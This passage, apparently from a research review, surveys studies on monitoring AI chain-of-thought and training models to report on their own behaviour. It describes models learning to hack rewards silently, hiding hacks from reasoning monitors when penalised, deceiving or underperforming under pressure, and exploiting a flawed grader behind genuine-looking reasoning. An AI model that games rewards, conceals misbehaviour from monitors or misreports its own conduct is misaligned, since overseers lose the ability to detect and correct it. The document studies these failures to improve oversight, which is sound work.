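If the signs of hacking are a fair measure of the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start, 11 silent and 89 open, there were 126 by the end, about 46 silent and 80 open. Silent hacks roughly quadrupled, but open ones fell by only about a tenth. The 61% drop in hacking-related words therefore makes the change in disclosure look larger than it was. Much of that drop must have come from the model using fewer such words per hack, or using them less often when it wasn't hacking.

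In a comparable run after Google had removed the reward's access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This supports Google's conclusion that the pressure on the reasoning caused the earlier decline. It makes it less likely that mentions faded for another reason, such as the model no longer needing to write about a hack it had practised many times.

The comparison doesn't establish that the pressure caused the 26% rise in hacking. A model often hacks more as training goes on because hacks earn reward. Google was also analysing an existing run rather than a purpose-built experiment, so the two runs may have differed in other ways. A single small pair of runs is also weak evidence of how large the effect would be in a production model. The figures don't show that the model intended to hide anything, since the table above gives the same result without any such intention.

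### Teaching disclosure before the hack is learned

Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tried to make hacks visible instead of preventing them. They used ordinary fine-tuning on example texts before reinforcement learning, and did not reward or penalise the reasoning text during reinforcement learning itself.

The researchers gave Llama 3.1 8B multiple-choice questions with a cue pointing to a wrong answer. When the cue changed Llama's answer but its reasoning didn't say so, Claude 4 Sonnet took Llama's reasoning from the same question without the cue and edited it to acknowledge the cue's influence. The researchers then trained Llama on the edited texts. This stage used only two cues: a black square beside an answer, and a wrong answer that the researchers had made Llama give before it reasoned.

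Next came reinforcement learning with a deliberately faulty reward. On 90% of the questions, the model earned the reward only by choosing the wrong answer that a cue pointed to. There were seven cues, including the original two. The main measure was the share of all responses that were undetected hacks:

$$(1-\text{share of influenced answers that mention the cue})\times\text{share of answers the cue influences}$$

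The table gives averages for the five cues that were absent from the fine-tuning.

| Training before reinforcement learning | Mentions before | Mentions after | Undetected hacks after |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 11% | 88% |
| To ignore cues | 4% | 1% | 99% |
| To mention cues | 43% | 94% | 6% |

All three models learned to follow the cues almost every time, so nearly all of the difference between them comes from whether they disclosed doing so. The model trained to ignore cues did worst. It had learned from texts that never mention cues, and when training with the faulty reward led it to use them again, it did so without mentioning them.

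The rise from 43% to 94% is striking because the reward depended only on the answer. Turpin and colleagues had expected the fine-tuning to make it easier for the model to learn the hack by reasoning about it openly. The rise makes sense if discussing the cue helps the model reach the cued answer more reliably.

The reinforcement learning included these five cues, but the disclosure training did not. In a stricter test, the researchers left three of them out of both stages. The rate of undetected hacks on those three cues was 15%, compared with 63% without the disclosure training. That is still a large improvement, although all the cues are fairly similar hints about a multiple-choice answer.

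A model could also score well by always claiming that a cue influenced it. Before reinforcement learning, the model correctly made no such claim in 97% of the cases where an unfamiliar cue had no effect. By the end of training, it mentioned cues almost every time. This was accurate because cues nearly always decided the answer in that environment, but it made the mentions less useful for identifying when a cue had mattered. The mentions also became vaguer. For example, "I notice I have a hint that the correct answer is C" doesn't show what the model would have answered without the hint.

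Turpin and colleagues also worry that on harder tasks, where a hack may take written reasoning to discover, a model trained to discuss hacks may find ones it would otherwise have missed.

### Rewarding reasoning that predicts the model's behaviour

Editing the reasoning to mention a cue requires knowing which cue to look for. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, use a more general standard, counterfactual simulatability. They run the model on an original question and an altered one, such as the same question without the cue. A second model, the simulator, reads the reasoning and answer for the original question and predicts the answer to the altered one. The reasoning scores

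$$F=\mathbf{1}\big[g(x_o,r_o,y_o,x_c)=y_c\big]$$

Here g is the simulator; x_o, r_o and y_o are the original question, reasoning and answer; and x_c and y_c are the altered question and the model's actual answer to it. The score is 1 if the prediction is right and 0 otherwise.

If the reasoning scores 0, the model tries to rewrite it, up to ten times, until the simulator predicts correctly. Training then makes the successful text r⁺ more likely and the failed text r⁻ less likely:

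$$\mathcal{L}=-R\log p(r^+,y^+\mid x)-0.4\,R\log\big(1-p(r^-,y^-\mid x)+\epsilon\big)$$

The weight R depends on whether the reasoning helped or misled the simulator, compared with a simulator that saw only the answer. The small constant ε keeps the logarithm finite.

This score also treats a false admission as an error, because if the model would have given the same answer without the cue, reasoning that attributes the answer to the cue leads the simulator to the wrong prediction. The score doesn't measure whether following the cue was sensible, so a trained model may be just as deferential as before, only more open about it. In one example, the user says they see nothing wrong with having eaten their husband's last donut. Before training, gpt-oss-120b answered that this was acceptable, without mentioning that the user's opinion had influenced it. After training, it first argued that eating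 the donut was wrong, then said it would adjust its response to the user's opinion, and gave the same answer as before.

On questions about whether one sentence follows from another, the simulator caught 87% of cue-influenced answers, up from 12%, with false alarms below 3%. Hase and Potts summarise such results by the geometric mean of the detection rate and the share of uninfluenced answers left unflagged. This measure rose by 31 to 48 points on four datasets. A simulator that saw only the answers hardly improved, so the gain came from the reasoning text.

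Some of the improvement carried over to six cues kept out of training. On these, gpt-oss-120b reached 81% when training used rewritten reasoning. Reinforcement learning on the same score without rewriting levelled off at about 67% and lengthened the reasoning from 137 words to 187, whereas rewriting left the length almost unchanged. The improvement also carried over to new subjects. The smaller gpt-oss-20b gained 28 to 47 points on three datasets it had not trained on.

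The increase didn't carry over to cues that argue against an answer, such as a comment marking one option as incorrect. For Qwen3-235B, the measure rose from 34% to 72% on cues that favour an answer, but only from 53% to 57% on cues that argue against one. Hase and Potts suspect this has to do with language models' difficulty with negation.

The effects were much smaller in the more general version of the method, where another model wrote related questions, for example by replacing "most" with "least". The simulator's accuracy improved by about two points at best, and on some datasets the gain came from more consistent answers rather than better reasoning. Training on cues didn't help with these related questions, nor did training on the questions help with cues. The models therefore seem to have learned to report a particular kind of influence, not to describe their reasoning accurately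 in general.

### Matching the reasoning to the outcome

Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Be Monitored*, trained models on a wider range of influences. Some prompts added relevant evidence or suggested an answer. Others pressured the model to underperform or to deceive. In the reinforcement learning version of their method, a judge model made two separate assessments. It read the answer without the reasoning to decide whether the target behaviour had occurred, and the reasoning without the answer to decide whether it openly cited the influence and committed to the behaviour. The reward was:

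| | Reasoning discloses | Reasoning doesn't disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Target behaviour occurs | +4 | −2 |
| Target behaviour doesn't occur | −2 | 0 |

Fu and colleagues also tried two methods that don't use this reward. In both, a copy of the original model receives extra instructions to make the influence clear, and the trained model, which doesn't see those instructions, learns to write like the copy.

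They tested three models on 12 tasks kept out of the training data, using three different monitors. Their main score multiplies the estimated share of influenced outcomes that the monitor catches by the share of other responses it leaves unflagged. The score rose in all 27 combinations of model, method and monitor, but by very different amounts. With the reward described above and one of the monitors, it rose from 46 to 76 out of 100 for Mistral Small, but only from 73.5 to 74.3 for Qwen3.5-9B. The test tasks involved the same broad families of influence as the training, so the results are stronger evidence about new tasks than about new kinds of influence.

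Part of the difficulty in measuring such gains is that a model might have behaved the same way without the influence. Let p₁ be the rate of the behaviour with the influence and p₀ the rate without it, and let T be the share of cases with the behaviour that the monitor flags. With R = (p₁ − p₀)/p₁, the share of outcomes actually caused by the influence that the monitor catches, r_c, lies between two bounds:

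$$\max\Big(0,\frac{T+R-1}{R}\Big)\le r_c\le\min\Big(1,\frac{T}{R}\Big)$$

Suppose a model gives a deceptive answer 80% of the time under pressure and 40% of the time without it, so R is 0.5. If the monitor flags 60% of the deceptive answers given under pressure, it may be catching anywhere from 20% to 100% of the ones the pressure caused. The main score uses the upper bound. When Fu and colleagues used the lower bound instead, 26 of the 27 combinations still improved. They caution that better scores don't establish that the reasoning is more faithful.

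The reward also creates a worrying incentive, because a model that ignores the pressure to deceive earns 0, while one that deceives and says why earns +4. In the example of the eight responses, adding a bonus of 0.5 for open hacks, with no penalty, would give open hacks an advantage of +0.5 and lower the average advantage of honest attempts from −0.42 to −0.67. Such a bonus can make misbehaviour both easier to see and more common. Hase and Potts's score avoids this, because reasoning earns full credit for correctly showing that a cue made no difference.

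### Making the reasoning informative

Two other approaches need no list of cues or behaviours. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, reward reasoning for being informative about the output. For each response i, they compare how probable the output o_i is after its own reasoning z_i with how probable it is on average after the reasoning in all K responses to the same prompt x:

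$$\hat I_i=\log\pi(o_i\mid z_i,x)-\log\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\pi(o_i\mid z_k,x)$$

The reward is this estimate divided by the output's length, up to a cap. Suppose there are four responses, and an output has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.05 after the reasoning from each of the other three. The average is about 0.24, so the estimate is log(0.8/0.24), or 1.2 nats, before the length division and cap. If the probability were 0.8 after all four, the reasoning would make no difference and the estimate would be zero.

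Anwar and colleagues tested this on hard mathematics problems with a flawed grader that accepted any negative number as correct. A monitor checked the reasoning for signs of hacking, and its verdict was part of the reward. The model learned to write genuine-looking reasoning and then give an answer that exploited the flaw. Adding the information reward reduced this behaviour and made the reasoning more transparent. They report that it prevented such concealment across several environments and preserved monitorability about as well as a reward that used the true labels. Because the reward isn't defined in terms of any particular hack, developers don't have to anticipate one, but this doesn't guarantee that its benefits carry over to new hacks.

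The theory explains why it might not. If O is the output, Z the reasoning, X the prompt and Y the property that a monitor is looking for, then

$$I(Y;Z\mid X)=I(O;Z\mid X)-I(O;Z\mid X,Y)$$

The reward raises the first term on the right, but a monitor needs the left-hand side, which stays the same if the last term rises by the same amount. For example, reasoning might reveal a lot about a program's structure and nothing about whether it cheats. The model also supplies the probabilities in the reward, so text that only the model can interpret would score as well as plain English. This is the same problem that arises when a selector and a predictor train together and develop a code. Anwar and colleagues expect this problem to be limited for now because current language models are not very good at hidden codes.

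In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) keep a reward that depends only on the task and change how training updates the model. They want information from the prompt to reach the answer only through the reasoning. One method blocks the answer's attention to the prompt while computing the update. Another leaves that attention in place but stops training from reinforcing it.

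These methods made shortcuts more visible in the reasoning, both on arithmetic problems with a hint that was right three quarters of the time and on code repair where models could store the expected test results. Jia and colleagues also trained a model on mathematics without hints, then added wrong hints at test time. In some settings, their methods made the model less likely to follow the wrong hints. This is a stronger test of generalisation than giving a new hint to a model already trained on hints, but it mostly measures whether the model resists hints, not whether it discloses using them.

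Even with the direct path blocked, the vectors at the positions of the reasoning tokens can contain information from the prompt that the words don't express, just as a BiLSTM's vectors for neighbouring words contained the gender of a hidden pronoun. One of Jia and colleagues' measures helps to check for this by testing how well a separate model can predict the answer from the reasoning.

### Whether to grade the reasoning

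OpenAI chose not to directly reward or penalise the reasoning text of its two gpt-oss models, so that developers could monitor it and researchers could study it, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). As a result, the reasoning may contain false statements or language that breaks OpenAI's safety standards, so the company tells developers not to show it to users without filtering or summarising it first.

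The best argument for this policy is that a failed penalty looks like a successful one. Anyone tracking only the hacking-related words in Google's run would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half. Google saw the failure only because it also looked for hacks in the solutions, and many kinds of misbehaviour have no such independent measure.

But leaving the reasoning ungraded preserves only the disclosure the model already makes, which may be very little. Yan and Hewitt's monitor missed most hacks even though nobody had graded the reasoning. Anwar and colleagues also found that concealment can arise when the text is neither rewarded nor penalised.

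The two sides disagree less than it might seem. Turpin and colleagues themselves advise against training on a monitor's verdicts to reduce hacking, and their method leaves the reasoning text ungraded while the model learns from the faulty reward. The evidence against penalising mentions of misbehaviour is fairly strong when the misbehaviour still earns reward. Training a model to disclose is different because the model doesn't lose reward by being open.

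Disclosure training seems worthwhile for influences that developers can describe in advance, as long as they test it with cues and monitors not used in training. The weak results on negative cues and general questions are good reasons not to rely on it more widely yet. If developers then penalise every response that admits to a hack, they are again penalising the mention of it. Turpin and colleagues suggest using the admissions to find and fix flaws in the reward before retraining, so that the hack is no longer rewarded.

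## Training a model to report on its own behaviour

Disclosure training changes what a model writes before it answers. Developers can also train a model to answer questions about its behaviour, such as whether it would have given the same answer without the user's hint. Anyone who can run the model can check such a report by removing the hint and asking the original question again. But training a model to give these reports can change the behaviour they describe.

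### Labels from the model itself

Interventions on the model can provide examples of faithful explanations, which people can't supply themselves. Suppose a multiple-choice question ends with the line "Hint: A". The model answers A, but when we delete the hint it answers B. The correct report is then that removing the hint would change the answer to B. If the model answers A both times, the correct report is that removing the hint would not change the answer. A program can produce thousands of these labels without human judgement.

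Models need training to report accurately on their own behaviour. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) asked Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, how a hint affected its answers. A report was correct only if it stated both whether the answer would change and what it would become. Before training, 8.9% of the reports were correct, and the model predicted a change in only 8.6% of cases, although the hint made a difference in about half. After training on examples, 83.4% of the reports were correct.

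### When the labels describe an earlier model

The labels come from the model before training, but fine-tuning changes the same parameters that produce the answers. Suppose the model originally answered A with the hint and B without it, so the label is "would change to B". If the model stops following the hint partway through training and answers B in both cases, the label becomes false, but training still rewards the model for repeating it.

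Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, studied what happens to the reports in this situation. They trained Qwen3-8B with the loss

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}_{(q,e)}\big[-\log p_{\mathcal M}(e\mid q)\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\mathcal M_0}(y\mid x)\,\|\,p_{\mathcal M}(y\mid x)\big)\big]$$

Here M₀ is the original model and M is the one in training. The first term is low when M, given the question q about its behaviour, assigns a high probability to the report e that was correct for M₀. The second term is a regulariser that penalises M for answering ordinary inputs x differently from M₀. For example, if M₀ gave two answers probabilities of 80% and 20% and M now gives each 50%, the second term is 0.19 before weighting by λ. In the main experiments λ was 1.

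The regulariser reduces the change in behaviour but doesn't prevent it. Guo and colleagues could therefore pick out the cases where an accurate report on the old model would differ from an accurate report on the new one, and see which model the trained reports matched. They did this for three tasks, training a separate model for each.

| Task | Cue | Reports matching the new model where the two differ |
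|---|---|---|
| Answer an exam question | A suggested answer | 79% |
| Judge whether someone in a Reddit post behaved badly | A system prompt that frames the post | 82% |
| Comply with a request or refuse it | The user's stated role, such as sex-education teacher | 63% |

The models were trained only on labels that described their old behaviour. Where the old and new behaviour differed, however, their reports mostly described the new. Guo and colleagues call this introspective coupling. Across all the exam questions, 88% of the reports correctly described the new model's behaviour and 78.5% correctly described the old model's.

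The researchers tested whether the new behaviour was simply easier to describe. They trained a fresh copy of the original Qwen3-8B on labels from the new model. This copy described the new model correctly in 78.5% of cases, while the new model described itself correctly in 88%. The new model also did well both on cases where the answer would change and on cases where it wouldn't, so it was not always giving the same answer. The effect appeared in four other models too, including one with 32 billion parameters.

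Without the regulariser, the effect reversed, and the reports matched the old model better than the new one. Behaviour also drifted much further. Near the end of training on the exam questions, the model's answers matched its original ones, both with and without the hint, in about 54% of cases, compared with 86% with the regulariser.

### Why the reports might follow the behaviour

A model can work out what it would answer without a hint simply by ignoring the hint and answering the question. This uses the model's current parameters, so its reports would track changes in its behaviour without new labels. If models do this, it would also explain why the effect was weakest for refusals, where the model would have to predict the character of a whole written response instead of a single letter.

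Guo and colleagues looked for signs that the report and the answer share a computation. They took pairs of exam questions with the same hint, where removing it would change the answer to one question but not the other. At one layer and word position at a time, they copied the network's internal values from the first run into the second, and measured the effect as

$$\text{NLD}=\frac{\ell_{\text{patched}}-\ell_{\text{second}}}{\ell_{\text{first}}-\ell_{\text{second}}}$$

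where ℓ is the score the network gives to a particular output. The result is 0 if the copying has no effect and 1 if it fully reproduces the first run's output. They did this once for the answer and once for the report. Positions that moved one tended to move the other, with a correlation of 0.89. The correlation was 0.53 in the model trained without the regulariser and 0.20 in the original model.

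This is decent evidence that the two computations overlap, but it is weaker than the figure of 0.89 suggests. The test used the answers the model gave with the hint, whereas a correct report depends equally on what the model would say without one. Guo and colleagues repeated the test with the answers given without the hint, and the correlation appeared only when they copied from "would change" questions into "would not change" ones. They do not explain why the two directions differ. The second test is also noisier, because the copied positions hold different words in the two questions.

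### What the coupling depends on

Their main hypothesis is that coupling requires the labels to stay reasonably accurate for the current model throughout training. Several results support this. Coupling appeared once λ reached about 0.005, the same point at which behaviour began to stay close to the original model's. In another experiment, they generated new labels at every step and deliberately made a fixed share of them wrong. When at least 70% of the labels were correct for the current model, its reports described it well. At 60% or below, the reports described both the current and the original model poorly. Behaviour was equally far from the original model's at every setting, so closeness to the labels seems to matter more than closeness to the original model.

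The labels can even come from a different model. Guo and colleagues replaced Qwen's labels with labels from Llama 3.1 8B, which matched Qwen's on only 53% of the questions, while still regularising behaviour towards the original Qwen. The trained model's reports matched its own behaviour better than they matched either set of labels, but the share of correct reports fell from 88% to 69%.

That 53% is hard to reconcile with a threshold of 70%, probably because the threshold doesn't apply generally. The researchers ran the experiment with wrong labels at five times their usual learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the parameters, because wrong labels did little damage at the usual rate.

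The learning rate also provides the best evidence against the hypothesis. When Guo and colleagues raised it, the model drifted further from the behaviour that the labels described, so coupling should have weakened. Instead, the gap between the two scores widened, although the reports became less accurate overall. Part of the widening is arithmetic, because the gap can come only from cases where the old and new models differ, and more drift produces more such cases. But this doesn't explain why the reports matched the new model better, when they had matched the old one better after drift without the regulariser.

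The kind of fine-tuning also affected the coupling. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) trains a small set of added parameters instead of the whole network, and its rank determines how many. At ranks of 80 or less, behaviour changed but there was no coupling. Coupling appeared at rank 96 and grew stronger up to 256, the highest rank tested. Guo and colleagues conclude that several factors are probably involved and say they don't yet have a complete explanation.

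### Keeping up with other training

Developers rarely train a model on reports alone, so the researchers added other training data that changed the model's behaviour but contained no reports about it. In one test, the model learned answers to nonsense questions, such as which label an imaginary classification scheme gives to an imaginary crystal. The researchers did not train it to report on these answers, but 90.5% of its reports about them were correct. On nonsense questions for which it had seen neither answers nor reports, 79.8% of its reports were correct.

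Coupling also persisted when the training data included more realistic material, such as real conversations with users and warm, empathetic replies of a kind known to make models more deferential. If this holds more widely, developers could train models to report on their own behaviour alongside everything else without constantly regenerating the labels. Most scores on tests of other abilities moved by only a few points, but a model trained on refusals and general web text lost about five points on school mathematics.

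The setting is narrow. Each model learned to report on one kind of cue and was tested on the same kind. The question named the cue, so the model never had to discover what had influenced it. The method also needs cues that sometimes change the answer and sometimes don't. In the examples, a stated role almost never turned compliance into a refusal, so the model never learned to report that outcome.

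### From one form of explanation to another

People ask for explanations in many forms, so it matters whether training on one form improves the others. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, tested three. The model had to name the most important word in a text, blank it out, or change the text so that the model's own classification would change. To make the labels, they blanked out each word w in turn and measured how much the probability of the model's answer ŷ fell:

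$$I(w\mid x)=p(\hat y\mid x)-p(\hat y\mid x_{-w})$$

The word with the largest drop was the correct explanation. For the third form, the researchers replaced that word with one that suited the model's second choice of answer. If the important word in "I hate waking up early" were "hate", the altered text would be "I love waking up early".

An explanation passed the test if the corresponding edit changed the model's answer. For a 13-billion-parameter model classifying the sentiment of tweets, training raised the share that passed from 14.0% to 25.5% for naming a word that supported the answer, from 11.0% to 20.4% for blanking the word out, and from 30.3% to 59.5% for rewriting the text to reverse the answer. Training on the correct sentiment labels instead did not help. Models trained on one type of explanation generally improved on the other two as well. The improvement carried over reliably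 to other classification tasks only for naming words.

The low pass rates are partly due to the test. Suppose removing "hate" lowers the probability of "negative" from 95% to 60%, and no other word matters as much. An explanation that names "hate" is right, but it fails the test because the answer is still "negative". Even the labels that Doi and colleagues constructed for naming words passed only about 30% of the time for this model.

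Doi and colleagues' accuracy figures also show that this training can change a model's behaviour a lot. They found no significant drop in classification accuracy, but one of the 7-billion-parameter models fell from 75.0% to 53.2% on news topics. A model whose answers have become easier to change could pass more of these tests without any gain in self-knowledge, and the comparison with ordinary classification training doesn't rule this out.

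### Answering a question and volunteering the answer

A model that can say, when asked, whether a word mattered may still fail to mention that word when explaining its answer. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) found this with two 8-billion-parameter models in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*. They inserted a word or a user's opinion into a question and checked whether the answer changed. For example, adding "secretly" to a statement that Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report might change a model's answer about Jordan's motive from being helpful to taking credit.

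Llama and Qwen models were first fine-tuned to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their decision. For inserted words, the correlation between these answers and the truth rose from about zero to 0.54 for Llama and from 0.11 to 0.55 for Qwen. But when the same models had to explain their decisions in their own words, they often failed to mention the influence or said that the word had no effect.

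The researchers then used reinforcement learning on the explanations. An explanation received a reward of 1 if it mentioned an insertion that had changed the answer, or left out one that hadn't, and 0 otherwise. Half of the insertions were influential, so a model that always mentioned them would be rewarded only half the time. With this training, the correlation between mentions and actual influence reached 0.54 for Llama and 0.40 for Qwen on inserted words. Training on one kind of insertion transferred little to the other. After training on inserted words, Llama did slightly better than chance on users' opinions (0.18), but training on opinions did not transfer to inserted words, and Qwen showed no transfer in either direction.

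The labels in this study came from the original models, and Cheah and colleagues did not measure how far the models' behaviour drifted during training. They warn that the explanations may have become more accurate partly because the models' decisions moved towards the labels.

*Self-CTRL* (2026) makes this second route a deliberate part of the training:

$$\mathcal{L}=\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{behaviour}}+(1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{explanation}}$$

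The explanation term rewards explanations that match the model's behaviour, and the behaviour term rewards behaviour that matches its explanations. Suppose a model reports that a user's opinion never affects its verdicts, but it does. The explanation term trains the model to report the effect, and the behaviour term trains it to stop deferring to the user. Many developers would prefer the second result, and Li and colleagues suggest that this kind of training could help to align models. But a rise in consistency alone doesn't show which change occurred, so testing whether a model has become better at describing itself also requires comparing its behaviour before and after training.

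### Behaviour that nobody planted

Planted cues are becoming less useful as a source of labels. Mayne and colleagues point out that the strongest models now largely ignore these cues, and that Anthropic stopped using this kind of test with Claude Sonnet 4.5. If a cue never changes the answer, every label is "would not change" and the model can't learn anything from them.

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) instead look for influences on a model's behaviour in ordinary use. Their system, CHIVE, runs a model on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations. A second model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, looks for unexpected behaviour, then runs 5 to 15 experiments in which it edits the prompt and measures how often the behaviour recurs. Each investigation costs roughly one or two dollars.

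In one case, Gemma 3 27B had to explain code containing the function `randomNum(max, min)`. In 26 of 30 responses, it claimed that `randomNum(10, 2)` returns values from 2 to 9, when the function actually returns values from 2 to 11. When CHIVE renamed the parameters to `a` and `b`, the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 responses. The original names had apparently misled the model.

Karvonen and colleagues turned these experiments into yes-or-no questions about whether a given edit would change the behaviour. They counted an edit as changing the behaviour if it moved the behaviour's rate by at least 50 percentage points, and as not changing it if the rate moved by at most 15. They trained Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B to answer such questions about themselves. Both models improved substantially on new investigations, including some with prompts from a different source. Both also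 got better at saying whether a planted hint had changed their answer, although the training had not targeted hints. Earlier studies had found narrower transfer, typically from one hint format or dataset to another.

Open-ended explanations were much harder to improve. The researchers also used the investigation reports to train the models to write out the causes of a behaviour. When asked why it had given an answer, the larger model then attributed the answer to a hint with 68% accuracy, up from 59%, but the smaller model did not improve. On new investigations, the trained models' explanations helped weak observers predict behaviour but misled strong ones, because the explanations contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

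The successful form of training is therefore the less useful one, as Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge. Someone who has already thought of an edit can run it and see what happens. A model's report would be most valuable when it identifies an influence nobody thought to test.

### Does a model know itself better than others do?

A model can report its behaviour correctly without any special self-knowledge, since an experienced observer might also guess that it will follow a professor's hint. Researchers usually test for self-knowledge by training a second model on the same data about the first, then checking whether the first still describes itself better than the second does. They call such an advantage privileged access.

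Li and colleagues found that models described themselves more accurately than a different model did on three kinds of question. On questions about removing a hint, Qwen3-8B described its own behaviour correctly in 83.4% of cases, compared with 58.1% for a Llama model trained on the same labels. On questions about how replacing part of the network's internal state would change the output, Qwen scored 64.0% and Llama 54.1%. The third kind was about what text, such as the names of cities, activates a given internal feature. Llama 3.1 8B scored 76 out of 100 when describing its own features, and Qwen scored 70 when describing the same model's features. But Llama 3 8B, a closely related model, scored 77, so the advantage seems to come from having similar internals rather than from being the same model.

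In these experiments, a copy of the model learned to describe the original, which stayed fixed. Li and colleagues note that this isn't strictly self-explanation, since the copy's own behaviour changes as it learns. Guo and colleagues later examined this gap between the copy and the original.

Karvonen and colleagues ran the same kind of comparison with Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B and found no advantage in either direction. A difference between the tasks may explain this. To report on a hint, a model can answer a short question again and compare the result with the hint. To predict the effect of renaming two parameters, it would have to anticipate a long response to a different prompt, and having the same weights as the model being predicted may not help much. Mayne and colleagues did find an advantage in models without this training, whose own explanations helped observers more than explanations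 by other models that had given the same answer. On present evidence, a model sometimes has useful information about itself that other models lack, depending on the question.

### Confessions

The reports discussed so far cover what influenced an answer, but developers also want to know whether a model broke its instructions or cheated, which it may have learned not to admit. Joglekar and colleagues (2025), at OpenAI, trained models to write a "confession" after the main answer. *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied* (2026) says the confession is rewarded for honesty, independently of the main answer. According to *Split Personality Training* (2026), the trained models' confessions rarely missed misbehaviour.

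Suppose a model earns 1 point if its program passes some tests and, separately, 1 point if its confession is accurate. If the model passes the tests with a hack, it earns 2 points in total for admitting the hack and 1 for denying it, so it always scores higher by admitting it. This avoids the problem with penalties on the chain of thought, which reward the model for not mentioning its hacks. The model also gains nothing by misbehaving in order to confess, since a successful honest attempt with an accurate report earns the same 2 points.

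But the model still gains as much from hacking as before. An honest attempt that fails earns only 1 point, even when the model reports it accurately, so the model has a reason to keep hacking and admit it. Deducting points for confessed hacks would again give the model a reason to deny them.

The honesty reward also depends on a grader that can tell whether the confession is true. If the grader misses a hack, a model that denies it still earns the reward. Training could then teach the model to confess only the things graders tend to notice. A model can also sincerely give a false report. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) argues that honest reports are limited by what the model knows about itself, and that confession training covers only one kind of report.

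Finally, the separate rewards still update the same parameters, and *Split Personality Training* warns that training those parameters for honesty could in theory make the model worse at its main task. It puts the honest reporter in a LoRA adapter that is switched off while the model writes its main answer, so training the reporter can't affect the main answers. This also keeps the labels accurate during that training, although they could become outdated if developers later retrain the main model.

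### A separate observer

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* adds an "observer" role to Qwen3.6-27B, alongside the usual user and assistant. The observer uses the same parameters as the assistant, but is rewarded only for accurate answers to questions about the assistant. These questions cover what the assistant is about to do and what explains a response it has already given, such as a hidden instruction to talk like a pirate. To prevent the assistant from changing, the researchers also trained it to keep producing its original outputs, much as Guo and colleagues did with their regulariser.

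The observer was tested on behaviour it had not been trained to detect, including lying, deferring to users and cheating on programming tasks. Its performance was measured by AUC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Method | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| Observer | 0.907 |
| The same training applied to the assistant itself | 0.877 |
| Training the assistant for general honesty | 0.864 |
| A stronger model reading the transcript | 0.828 |
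| Asking the untrained assistant | 0.776 |

Two larger models trained on the observer's data scored only 0.684 and 0.647, which supports the idea that sharing parameters helps. The observer's lead disappeared when the methods had to reason in writing and state a probability. The observer then scored 0.823, and the model reading the transcript scored 0.822. The study covers one model, and the test of cheating had only 40 examples.

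The assistant changed anyway. After the observer's training, asking the assistant about its behaviour gave an AUC of 0.892, up from 0.776, and every other method also improved on average. The paper offers three possible reasons: the assistant's misbehaviour may have become more obvious, its ability to report may have improved, or its internal states may have become easier to read. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations. However, most methods got worse at detecting cheating and false claims about having run code.

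The observer did slightly worse on the changed assistant than on the original, scoring 0.899 compared with 0.907. It was trained on labels that described the original, using a LoRA adapter of rank 32, well below the rank at which Guo and colleagues began to see coupling. The difference is small and the tasks are not the same, so this may be a coincidence. Still, an observer may not stay accurate when the model it describes changes.

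Training one role affects the other, so the paper advises against using the observer's reports to train the assistant. The assistant might otherwise learn to behave in ways the observer doesn't detect.
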